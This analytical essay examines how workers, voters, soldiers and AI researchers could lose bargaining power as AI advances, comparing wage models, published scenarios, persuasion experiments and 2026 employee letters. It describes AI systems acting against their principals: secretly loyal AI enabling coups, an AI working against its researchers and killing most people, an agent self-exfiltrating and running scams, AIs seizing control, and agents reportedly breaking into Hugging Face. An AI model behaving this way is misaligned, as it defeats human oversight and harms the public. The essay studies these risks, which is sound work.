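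The elasticity also depends on what companies choose to build. Brynjolfsson warned in *The Turing Trap* (2022) against putting too much effort into AI that imitates people. If machines did all the work, the public could still live on redistributed income, but would be in "a weak bargaining position" if the people who controlled the technology changed their minds.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

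A fixed elasticity leaves out the possibility that AI takes over more and more tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this by breaking all work into tiny tasks and ranking them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. The limit of what machines can do moves up the ranking every year. People or machines can do the tasks below the limit, and only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so the economy needs all of them.

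In a small example with invented numbers, the economy has one unit of labour and nine units of machines, neither of which grows, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 10.0 | 1.0 |

As in the simplified version that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first and collapse before machines can do everything. Here they peak when machines can do a little under 70 percent of tasks. By 90 percent, wages have lost all their gains and a worker is worth no more than a machine.

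More machines postpone the fall in wages. With 19 units of machines instead of nine, the wage with 90 percent of tasks automated would be 3.6. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which eventually pulls wages down, and investment, which pushes them up. Once machines can do every task, investment can't keep wages from collapsing.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates four futures. In "business as usual", some tasks are always too complex to automate, and output and wages grow forever at about the pace of the past century. In two others, machines can do every task, after 20 years in one and five in the other. Growth is about ten times as fast, but wages collapse on the way to full automation. In the fourth, AI automates many office tasks quickly and then meets a long run of harder ones. Wages collapse at first and recover after enough investment.

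Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is closest to business as usual. They could point to the new kinds of work that have appeared since 1940. But Korinek and Suh argue that a new job only combines old tasks in a new way. For example, writing instructions for AI involves deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. If machines can already do each of those, inventing the job doesn't help workers. Much therefore depends on whether some human ability will remain beyond machines, and Korinek and Suh assume an answer in each scenario of their model.

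Workers could also protect themselves by law. If a country reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages could keep growing even when machines could do all the work. Slower automation would also help workers, but the country would give up a growing part of its potential output. Both remedies need voters who can get a law passed and keep it in force. In the table, workers have the most bargaining power around the peak. If automation advanced steadily over 20 years, they would have about four years between the peak and the bottom to use it.

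Averages can also hide differences in bargaining power between workers. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues most other workers' labor. A strike by a few superstars might be very effective, but they would have little reason to strike for anyone else.

### Cheaper organising and open models

Some writers expect ordinary people to gain power. The economist David Autor (2024) thinks AI could extend expert work to many more people, so that a nurse, for example, could do some of what only doctors do now. That would strengthen the nurse's bargaining power and presumably weaken the doctor's.

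AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, might also make it easier for people to act together. Suppose a landlord overcharges 400 tenants by $240 a year each. Together they lose $96,000 a year, but no single tenant has enough at stake to spend 20 hours reading leases, finding the others and preparing a complaint. If an agent did nearly all of that work, the tenants could act as a group. A union could similarly use agents to compare contracts across an industry.

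Citizens can also use AI to watch officials. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil began building Rosie, a program that checked the expense claims of members of Congress and publicised suspicious ones. Public records are often too long for anyone to read in full. AI can read them, but someone with authority still has to act on what it finds.

Tenants who use AI agents in a dispute with their landlord may gain little, because the landlord can use agents too. AI as Normal Technology notes that in legal services, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race that does little for society. If both sides file ten times as many documents and the court has the same number of judges, the tenants may just wait longer. Agents also can only increase leverage that people already have. They could help 10,000 clerks coordinate a strike in an afternoon, but the strike would fail if the company could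 run without the clerks. Agents would do more for voters, whose votes still give them leverage as long as elections are fair.

People who rely on an agent also have to trust whoever runs it. Open models, which anyone can download, solve part of this problem, because a company can't secretly change or switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because it would concentrate power. Chinese models, many of them open, are not far behind American ones. But people who download a model still need computers to run it, and a citizens' group might run a few copies while a company or a government runs millions. Criminals can also download open models.

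### AI against champion debaters

Votes protect people only if voters can make up their own minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a June 2026 preprint from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, that tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing minds. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that in people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

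The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
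| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

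AI won largely because it wrote more, and faster. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, coached debaters did just as well.

These experiments are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving to charity needn't be against one's interests, and the debaters wrote without a team or AI tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected human limits to let AI pull far ahead in only a few tasks, and slow typing turned out to be such a limit.

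It is harder to say how much this threatens elections. Participants had agreed to take part, whereas a voter can close the chat. Each heard from only one side, and the group measured their opinions right after the conversation. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. AI as Normal Technology observed in September 2025 that the AI election manipulation many people had predicted had not happened. Still, a campaign could hold millions of such conversations at once, and one that could afford far more than its rivals would have a real advantage. A tenants' group with no budget for canvassers could use the same tools on a smaller scale. The speed experiment suggests that a law limiting how much and how fast political chatbots write could be a safeguard, although it would be hard to enforce on open models.

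### Slow adoption after the advances of 2026

The joint statement of November 2025 said that by 2027 or 2028 AI could match experts on every benchmark cited in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5 percent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard test and 99.9 percent with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

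Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough like this shouldn't change anyone's view, because they never predicted that AI would stop improving. Their position is consistent, but it means that test scores can hardly count as evidence against it. Adoption data could, but so far they mostly support it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, which is roughly what Narayanan would expect if writing code is a third of the job.

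Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. AI agents did less well in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that scientists had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and companies have since surpassed the model the agents used.

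The obstacles that slow AI's spread elsewhere are weakest inside the companies that make it. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust to let AI run its experiments, and its staff already know how to use it. AI could therefore spread quickly within the few leading companies while spreading slowly through the rest of the economy. Most workers would still have jobs and could still strike, but, like the public in AI 2027, they might not know what the companies had built.

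## When each kind of leverage is lost, and which assumptions decide it

Published scenarios disagree about which part of the economy AI would change first and how long people would have to react. If AI transforms a few leading companies long before it reaches the rest of the economy, the public could lose control of its government while nearly everyone still has a job. If it reaches ordinary offices first, people could lose their wages but keep their votes for a while.

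| Account | What starts the loss | Goes first | Goes last | Years from start to lock-in | What makes it irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms and governments hand work to cheaper AI | No fixed order, though most examples start with the economy | No fixed order | No date given | Failures in the economy, culture and the state feed one another |
| Intelligence curse | Employers stop hiring juniors | Economic | Political and coercive | 1 to 5 after AI beats people at most work (an assumption) | The state lives on AI income, and surveillance and drones make revolt hopeless |
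| AI-enabled coup | A head of state or company chief plots | Coercive or political | Economic | No date given | Machines replace soldiers, then the remaining workers |
| Secret coup by a company chief | He makes his AI secretly loyal to him | Political | Economic and coercive, together | A little over 1 | Every institution depends on his AI |
| AI 2027, race ending | A company hides its best AI | Political | Economic | About 1 | AI with its own goals advises the government |
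| AI 2027, slowdown ending | A company hides its best AI | Political | Economic | 1 to 3, if it happens | A committee controls the AI and the robot army |
| AI 2040 | A treaty allows AI to replace most workers | Economic | Political (people keep the vote) | No lock-in planned | Nothing, if payments and elections last until 2040 |
| AI as normal technology | Nothing for at least 50 years | None | None | None | Nothing |

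All the precise dates come from stories, whose writers had to choose some date. Drago and Laine rely on a range that Drago assumed, and the gradual-disempowerment and coup papers give no interval. So the difference between one year and five is weak evidence about how long the public would have.

### What the writers agree on

Nearly all of these writers think citizens have had leverage because powerful people needed them. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments need people's cooperation as well as their work, because collecting taxes and keeping order depend on most people complying without force. GO-Science, the British government's science office, describes a social contract in which people contribute mental and physical labour in exchange for resources, and warns that AI could challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic largely because they expect employers to keep needing people.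 The AI 2040 plan depends least on people being needed, since it relies on votes and savings to protect those who no longer work.

In most of the scenarios, formal rights can also outlast real power. Americans vote in 2028 in both AI 2027's slowdown ending and the story of the secret coup, although a committee already controls the leading AI in the first and a company chief does in the second. Elections also continue under relative disempowerment, but after a military coup the new ruler may abolish them at once.

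This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the writers know one another's work and so the eight accounts are not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Davidson of Forethought advised the think tank that produced one of the scenario sets below, though it notes that their help does not imply endorsement. AI 2027 also cites Drago.

### Whether people lose their jobs or their say first

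Drago and Laine start with a company that buys AI, while AI 2027 starts with a company that builds it. This explains much of their disagreement about the order in which citizens lose each kind of leverage. The buyer replaces its staff, which the public can see. The builder can use AI on its own research for months before it sells anything, and its CEO or the government may gain enormous power in that time.

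Citizens could be losing their jobs and their control of the government at the same time, so which they lose first depends on which process is faster. The order matters because people need different defences in each case. If they lose their jobs first, they get a warning and can still vote for a government that will tax AI. If they lose control of the government first, they can still strike, but they may not know they have a reason to.

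### Five assumptions that change the endings

Slower progress would change how citizens lose leverage in AI 2027. In the story, the leak comes nine months after the company decides to hide its AI, and in the race ending the public loses its last plausible chance about two months later. AI 2027 says progress could be five times slower. At that pace the leak would come in October 2030, weeks before congressional elections, and the last chance would pass in August 2031. Voters would already have chosen a president in 2028. AI products would also have had more time to spread, so many more people would have lost their jobs and public anger would be harder to ignore. The story would start to resemble the intelligence curse, in which jobs go first.

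The number of companies with the strongest AI matters most in the secret coup, where the plotter's AI is too capable for his rivals' tests to reveal its hidden loyalty. A rival with equally good AI would have a decent chance of finding it, and the plot might end in a scandal instead of a dictatorship. But equally matched companies also compete hard for customers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into replacing people. More companies with the strongest AI would therefore make a coup less likely but do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, and may speed it up.

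In AI 2027's race ending, the AI doesn't obey its owners, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. If it had obeyed, people would probably have survived under whoever controlled the company, much as they do in the secret coup. But obedience hardly affects when citizens lose their influence, because they would have had little say by the end of 2027 in either case. An AI that reliably obeys protects the public from the AI itself, but it can also make a dictator more secure.

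The intelligence curse depends on how far AI replaces people. In the earlier example, GDP triples from 100 to 300, workers' share falls from 60 to 10 percent, and a school programme that costs 1.5 stops paying for itself. If people instead remain hard to replace and workers keep 60 percent, wages are 180, the programme raises them by 18, and the government collects 6 in extra tax. The programme would still pay for itself at any labour share above 15 percent, or above 45 percent if its cost tripled along with the economy. The state could therefore still have a financial reason to educate the remaining workers after a large fall in labour's share, provided that education stayed cheap. This would do little for the workers AI had replaced.

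The last assumption concerns whether institutions keep working once powerful people's incentives change. AI 2040 and the intelligence curse describe similar economies, in which AI does most of the work and supplies most of the revenue. In AI 2040 the government keeps paying people and holding honest elections. If it stopped in about 2037, the result would be the intelligence curse, because most people would have given up work and the AI safeguards planned for 2040 would not yet exist. If the courts and legislature kept working in Drago and Laine's scenario, people could live much as they do in AI 2040.

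Nobody knows whether institutions would hold, and some models leave the question out. Jedlička cites one by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so no government or public movement can interfere. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. That describes a parliament deciding whether to buy robot soldiers better than it describes a firm whose competitors have already adopted the technology, since the firm may go bankrupt if it refuses.

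### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios that vary two of these assumptions, how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In the online version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, "fast" means that AI-automated research leads towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and "gradual" means that progress levels off and leaves narrower systems. Development is centralised if one actor dominates and decentralised if several compete. Each scenario has two possible endings.

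| Scenario and ending | Workers | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter (2029) | Most have time to adapt | AI is cheap and open to everyone |
| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem (2029) | Hackers hit small firms hardest | Protesters can't recall AI models already online, but governments ban new large open ones |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy (2029) | AI does about 40 percent of American cognitive work, and many graduates lose their jobs | Protests grow, though many marchers rely on AI themselves |
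| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail (2029) | AI gradually takes office jobs | Elections continue, but companies can block laws |
| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia (2032) | Unemployment rises where labour protection is weak, and governments redistribute wealth | Public fear helps to bring about a treaty and a 25 percent AI tax |
| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause (2031) | The story says little about jobs | Trust stays low, and a new president loosens the pause to compete with China |
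| Arms Race: Hot War (2028) | Junior programmers lose their jobs first | Protests against secret AI projects achieve little |
| Arms Race: Multipolar World (2029) | Many stop investing in their careers | People live under constant threat of war, and governments restrict commercial AI |
| Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution (2032) | Most remaining jobs are physical or involve personal contact, and most countries pay a basic income | AI consults people, but many withdraw from civic life |
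| Take-off: Loss of Control (2032) | AI no longer needs anyone | Emergency elections produce leaders who all follow the AI systems' agenda |

Silicon Blackmail is the most useful of these on leverage, because its AI companies threaten to withhold something others depend on, as workers do in a strike. By mid-2027 three American companies control about 85 percent of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data rules, the companies warn that they may reduce their service or leave Europe. European firms depend on the AI by then, so the EU weakens the rules. The companies later make the same threat to American states that want audits of AI used in hiring and lending, and no state wants to be the one that loses access.

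In this story, the public keeps its civil liberties and most people still have jobs, but the companies can now threaten to leave Europe, and voters have no threat to match it. A few companies can control the market as effectively as one if they act together. They would lose a huge number of paying customers by leaving, though, and a joint threat could expose them to antitrust cases. If dozens of firms sold similar AI, Europe could change suppliers.

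The two Take-off endings share the same history until 2030, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of whether AI does what people want. By 2030 AI runs entire organisations, human managers mostly approve what it recommends, and the public has already lost most of its influence. In one ending the AI systems still broadly look after people, although some have developed interests of their own, such as solving mathematical problems, that occasionally compete with human needs. In the other the AI systems kill dozens of leaders, then build a successor that takes over the world, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left.

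Public pressure achieves most in the Diplomacy scenario, but only after something goes visibly wrong. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 through scams and thefts. The company soon shuts the copies down, but journalists uncover the details and their reports frighten the public. The President asks companies to pause further deployments, and governments agree to fund safety research together. An earlier scientific paper had described a model that nearly copied itself out in the same way, but politicians largely ignored it.

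In the Arms Race scenario, demonstrators in several countries demand openness about the secret AI projects, with little effect. Both governments believe AI could determine which country is militarily superior. This rivalry probably explains why they don't give in, as it does for the President in AI 2027.

The stories include little ordinary economic pressure. *The future of AI* warns that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist AI, yet no workers strike in any of the ten endings. The study has numerical projections for computing power and how much AI research AI systems do, but none for wages, unemployment or votes.

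### Six scores in the British government's scenarios

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* separates more of the assumptions by scoring each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six scales. A 1 is the lowest plausible result for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete and good AI is affordable. A high security score means AI acts as its operators intend and criminals do relatively little damage with it.

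| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, and wages in jobs that use AI grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, firms automate most remote work and unemployment reaches the level of a recession. Only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs, many at lower pay. Employers' choices about replacing people, and the laws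 that limit those choices, can therefore matter as much to workers as how good the AI is.

These two scenarios also differ in distribution, adoption, security and cooperation, so comparing them can't establish which difference explains their outcomes. GO-Science expects better AI to generally bring wider adoption, but concedes that law, culture or limited access could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable.

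Open Frontier and Slow Burn also have the same capability score, but job losses reach further up in Open Frontier, where cheap open models make AI easier to adopt. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. In Slow Burn, the losses mostly stay within junior jobs, and some employers hire fewer people. Having many suppliers keeps one company from dominating customers, but employers can still replace staff cheaply.

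Britain does badly in Transformation Economy because two American companies develop the leading systems and much of the profit goes abroad. Wage taxes fall while welfare spending rises. Falling wages also reduce what people buy, which cancels nearly all the growth expected from AI, so companies still have some reason to care whether the public has money. That reason is weaker in Take-Off, because luxury spending and investment keep the economy growing while millions of people are out of work. People there have lost much of their leverage as customers as well as workers.

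Populist parties campaign against AI in both Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, although the two economies are very different. In Slow Burn the opposition deters some organisations from using AI. In Transformation Economy there are large protests and AI is the decisive political issue, but adoption still gets the highest possible score. This is probably because firms in Transformation Economy have far more to gain from AI, and more to lose if they hold back while their competitors don't.

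GO-Science leaves out any response by the British government, so it can't show whether those parties would win anything. It also gives no likelihoods and says little about what happens after 2030, when lock-in would be more probable. It suggests public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene.

Both sets of scenarios also neglect coercive leverage at home. They describe drones, cyberattacks and automated military planning, but the attackers are mainly foreign states, criminals or AI systems pursuing their own goals. Davidson advised the Centre for Future Generations, yet none of its ten endings shows a human leader replacing his country's soldiers with machines and using the machines against its citizens. Officials who tested their policies only against these fifteen futures would not test them against a coup.

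## The last people whose cooperation is needed

As AI takes over more work, fewer people can stop anything by refusing to cooperate. The rest of the public would depend heavily on those few, because only they could still make powerful people listen. The group in that position is different in each of the main accounts.

### Who would be left

For Forethought, they are the soldiers, police officers and officials whom a would-be dictator depends on until robots and AI can do their jobs.

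*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, describes AI replacing a company's staff from the bottom up, so senior managers are the last people the owner needs. These managers have a financial reason not to help anyone below them, because large companies usually pay their top executives mostly in shares, which tend to rise when the wage bill falls.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, firms stop needing workers but still have to please their owners and customers. Consumers can boycott a company only if they have money to spend. People who live on a state payment can choose which companies receive it, but not how large it is.

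| Account | Needed last | What they can refuse to do | What would end their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | Soldiers, police and officials | Carry out orders | Robots and AI that obey one leader |
| Intelligence curse | Senior managers | Run the company | AI whose judgement the board trusts more |
| Gradual disempowerment | Owners and consumers | Invest or buy | Losing their income, or letting AI decide for them |
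| AI 2027, before the leak | The best AI researchers | Guide the research | AI with better research judgement |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Factory workers, then committee members | Build robots, or keep quiet | Enough robots, or a purge of the committee |

### The researchers of June 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how engineers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, lose their bargaining power almost month by month. In March 2027, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any person. The company's research goes only four times as fast, because coding was just one part of the job. OpenBrain keeps its engineers because the AI still lacks "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

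By June most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still add something, but when they suggest an idea, the AI often answers at once with a report showing it tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. These researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up, and they know that "these are the last few months that their labor matters".

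Even then, research would slow by 50 percent if all of OpenBrain's people left. The company is making about a year's worth of progress in AI methods every month, and without them it would make about six months' worth. A two-month walkout would therefore set it back one month. That is a serious threat, because its Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

But the AI would improve during the strike by about as much as it once did in a year, so the company would need the strikers less when they returned than when they walked out. The government could also easily reply that a strike would help China. By August the Chinese project is moving at half of OpenBrain's pace or less, so a strike that halved OpenBrain's speed could wipe out most of its advantage.

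OpenBrain has also made it hard for its staff to organise. It pushes out employees who sympathise with AI safety, and loses little by doing so because AI already does so much of the work. In August the government wiretaps the remaining staff to catch a spy, and would presumably overhear anyone planning a walkout.

The researchers' biggest problem is that they find evidence only in September that their newest AI is working against them, about three months after their labour had nearly stopped mattering. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to shelve the system and return to an older one. The company's leaders hesitate, and because the team can't credibly threaten to strike, someone leaks the memo to the press. The researchers could have struck in June, but they would have had only a suspicion to act on.

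A leak takes only one person, so a secret is more likely to get out when more people know it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody talks is 87 percent when 200 people know and 18 percent when 20 do. The 1 percent is invented, but a company that automates its research makes leaks less likely because fewer people know its secrets, even if nobody becomes more loyal. Forethought wants AI systems to alert outsiders when somebody asks them to help with a coup, which could make up for some of the missing informants. But the company would have to build this into its AI, and the head of the company might be the person planning the coup.

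Researchers who expected to lose their leverage would do better to ask for lasting rules than for money. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model hold out for the vote for the same reason: promises of money can be broken once the people they were made to lose their leverage. Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and that separate teams of people control different stages of development. A company has little reason to keep such rules once it no longer needs the staff, so a government or court would have to enforce them.

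### Factory workers and committee members in 2028

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, human researchers become important again for a few months. Hundreds of safety researchers join the project. AI still does most of the thinking, but nobody fully trusts it, so people read the experiment reports and argue over what is safe. By April 2028 the researchers can't keep up, and AI has written most of the case for its own safety. Some researchers beg for more time, but the company fears its Chinese rival and presses on.

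By then both governments need factory workers. American plants make about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of those plants could yield 100,000 robots a month. New recruits work in shifts around the clock under AI direction, so anyone who can follow instructions can replace a striker.

The workers could still win if they all walked out together, since there aren't yet enough robots to replace them and the Pentagon gets the first ones. But every shift they work brings the end of their leverage closer. Output should reach a million machines a month by the middle of 2028. At that rate, a year's output would be about equal to the number of factory workers in the United States, though many of the machines would be vehicles or assembly equipment.

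The last check is the threat that a member of the Oversight Committee will expose the others, and few people could do that. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that a majority set on keeping power could purge the objectors, overrule them or placate them with small concessions.

### What happened when soldiers refused

In Petrograd in 1917, troops of the Volynsky regiment obeyed an order to fire on a crowd and killed dozens of people. The next morning they refused to go out again, shot the officer in charge and went to other barracks to ask for support. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them by evening, and the Tsar abdicated within the week.

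In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters. His superiors replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and the 38th Army went into the city and killed civilians.

A theory by the political scientist Naunihal Singh helps explain why the Petrograd soldiers succeeded and Xu failed. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, summarised it in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already succeeded. Some call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them everyone has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anybody objects. Even a tenth of the army can win this way, because the others don't know how many of their colleagues also dislike the new ruler. In Petrograd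 the mutineers showed the other regiments that they would not be alone.

South Korean soldiers did much less and still helped to defeat President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt at martial law. He declared it on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many moved slowly and avoided using force, while crowds got in their way. Legislators voted down the decree less than three hours after he announced it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to the crowds and to the reluctance of soldiers and police.

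Soldiers' reluctance was enough in Seoul because Yoon had nobody else to send. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of an army's robots were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a crisis. Human soldiers who merely stood aside would not stop it either. They would have to fight the plotter's robots, which is much more to ask of a frightened twenty-year-old than walking slowly. Soldiers could therefore lose most of their power to stop a coup while they still made up 90 percent of the army.

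Officials who refuse an order also warn everyone else. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy, but the next in line carried out the order. The resignations delayed the firing by only a few hours, but they helped cause an uproar that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned the next year. If an AI system had carried out the order, nobody would have resigned and the public would have had less warning.

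### Whether they would act for everyone else

The Petrograd soldiers were mostly peasants and workers in uniform, and many had families who were short of bread too. AI researchers have less in common with the public. Their power was clearest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of them owned shares they were about to sell at a high price. In the story, OpenBrain's employees use their leverage in a similar way, to keep their chief executive when the White House considers a replacement.

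Such a small group would also be cheap to buy off. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early 2028. Giving a billion dollars to each of the 200 or so researchers who knew its main secret a year earlier would cost the company 2 percent of its value. Similarly, in some economic models wages rise before they collapse, since the last workers an employer needs may be very well paid just before it stops needing them.

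An AI that killed most people would kill researchers too. They are therefore more likely to help the public against an AI that escapes control than against a chief executive who takes over a country and keeps his staff rich.

### The employee letters of 2026

Some AI workers have taken up causes that bring them no money. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing the letter "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*, the letter asked their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

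The letter had more than 200 signatures on 26 February, according to Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and later nearly a thousand. But Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The Pentagon was in much the same position as Xu's superiors in 1989, who could get around his refusal because others were willing to do the job. The signers seem to have understood this, since they asked the companies to refuse together.

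"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signers on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), all from companies building the most advanced AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this as a demand to slow down now.

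Signers of the 2026 letter made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). The staff counts come from LinkedIn and include non-researchers, so the share among researchers may be higher. Still, over 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter about Altman. That letter also made a threat, while the 2026 letter was a petition that a chief executive was happy to sign.

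Companies did slow down a little in the following weeks, but probably for other reasons. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The letter may have made this easier for Amodei and Altman, but Amodei had signed it himself, so his staff hardly forced him to act.

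The government gave the signers less than they had asked for. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

### How much AI research still needs people

The employees' bargaining power depends on how far their companies could get without them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. They also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone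 on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic's figure for August, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, also refers to work that people supervise. If the whole staff walked out, no one would supervise that work or lead the rest. In June 2027, the fictional OpenBrain could still work at half speed without its people, so Anthropic's employees probably have considerably more leverage today than OpenBrain's researchers have then. The comparison is rough, because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the speed. A strike would do even more damage if everything else has to wait for the tasks people still do.

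If the figure kept rising by about four percentage points a month, as it did between February and August, it would pass 50 percent in February 2027. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't easily check either company's numbers. A company raising money gains by looking advanced, though one that wanted to reassure its staff or regulators might prefer a low figure. The independent test of AI agents by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two cases, but it suggests that research judgement is still scarce.

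Employees can check the figures better than anyone outside because they know how often they have to correct the AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, its researchers have about 17 months left in which a strike could stop most of its research.

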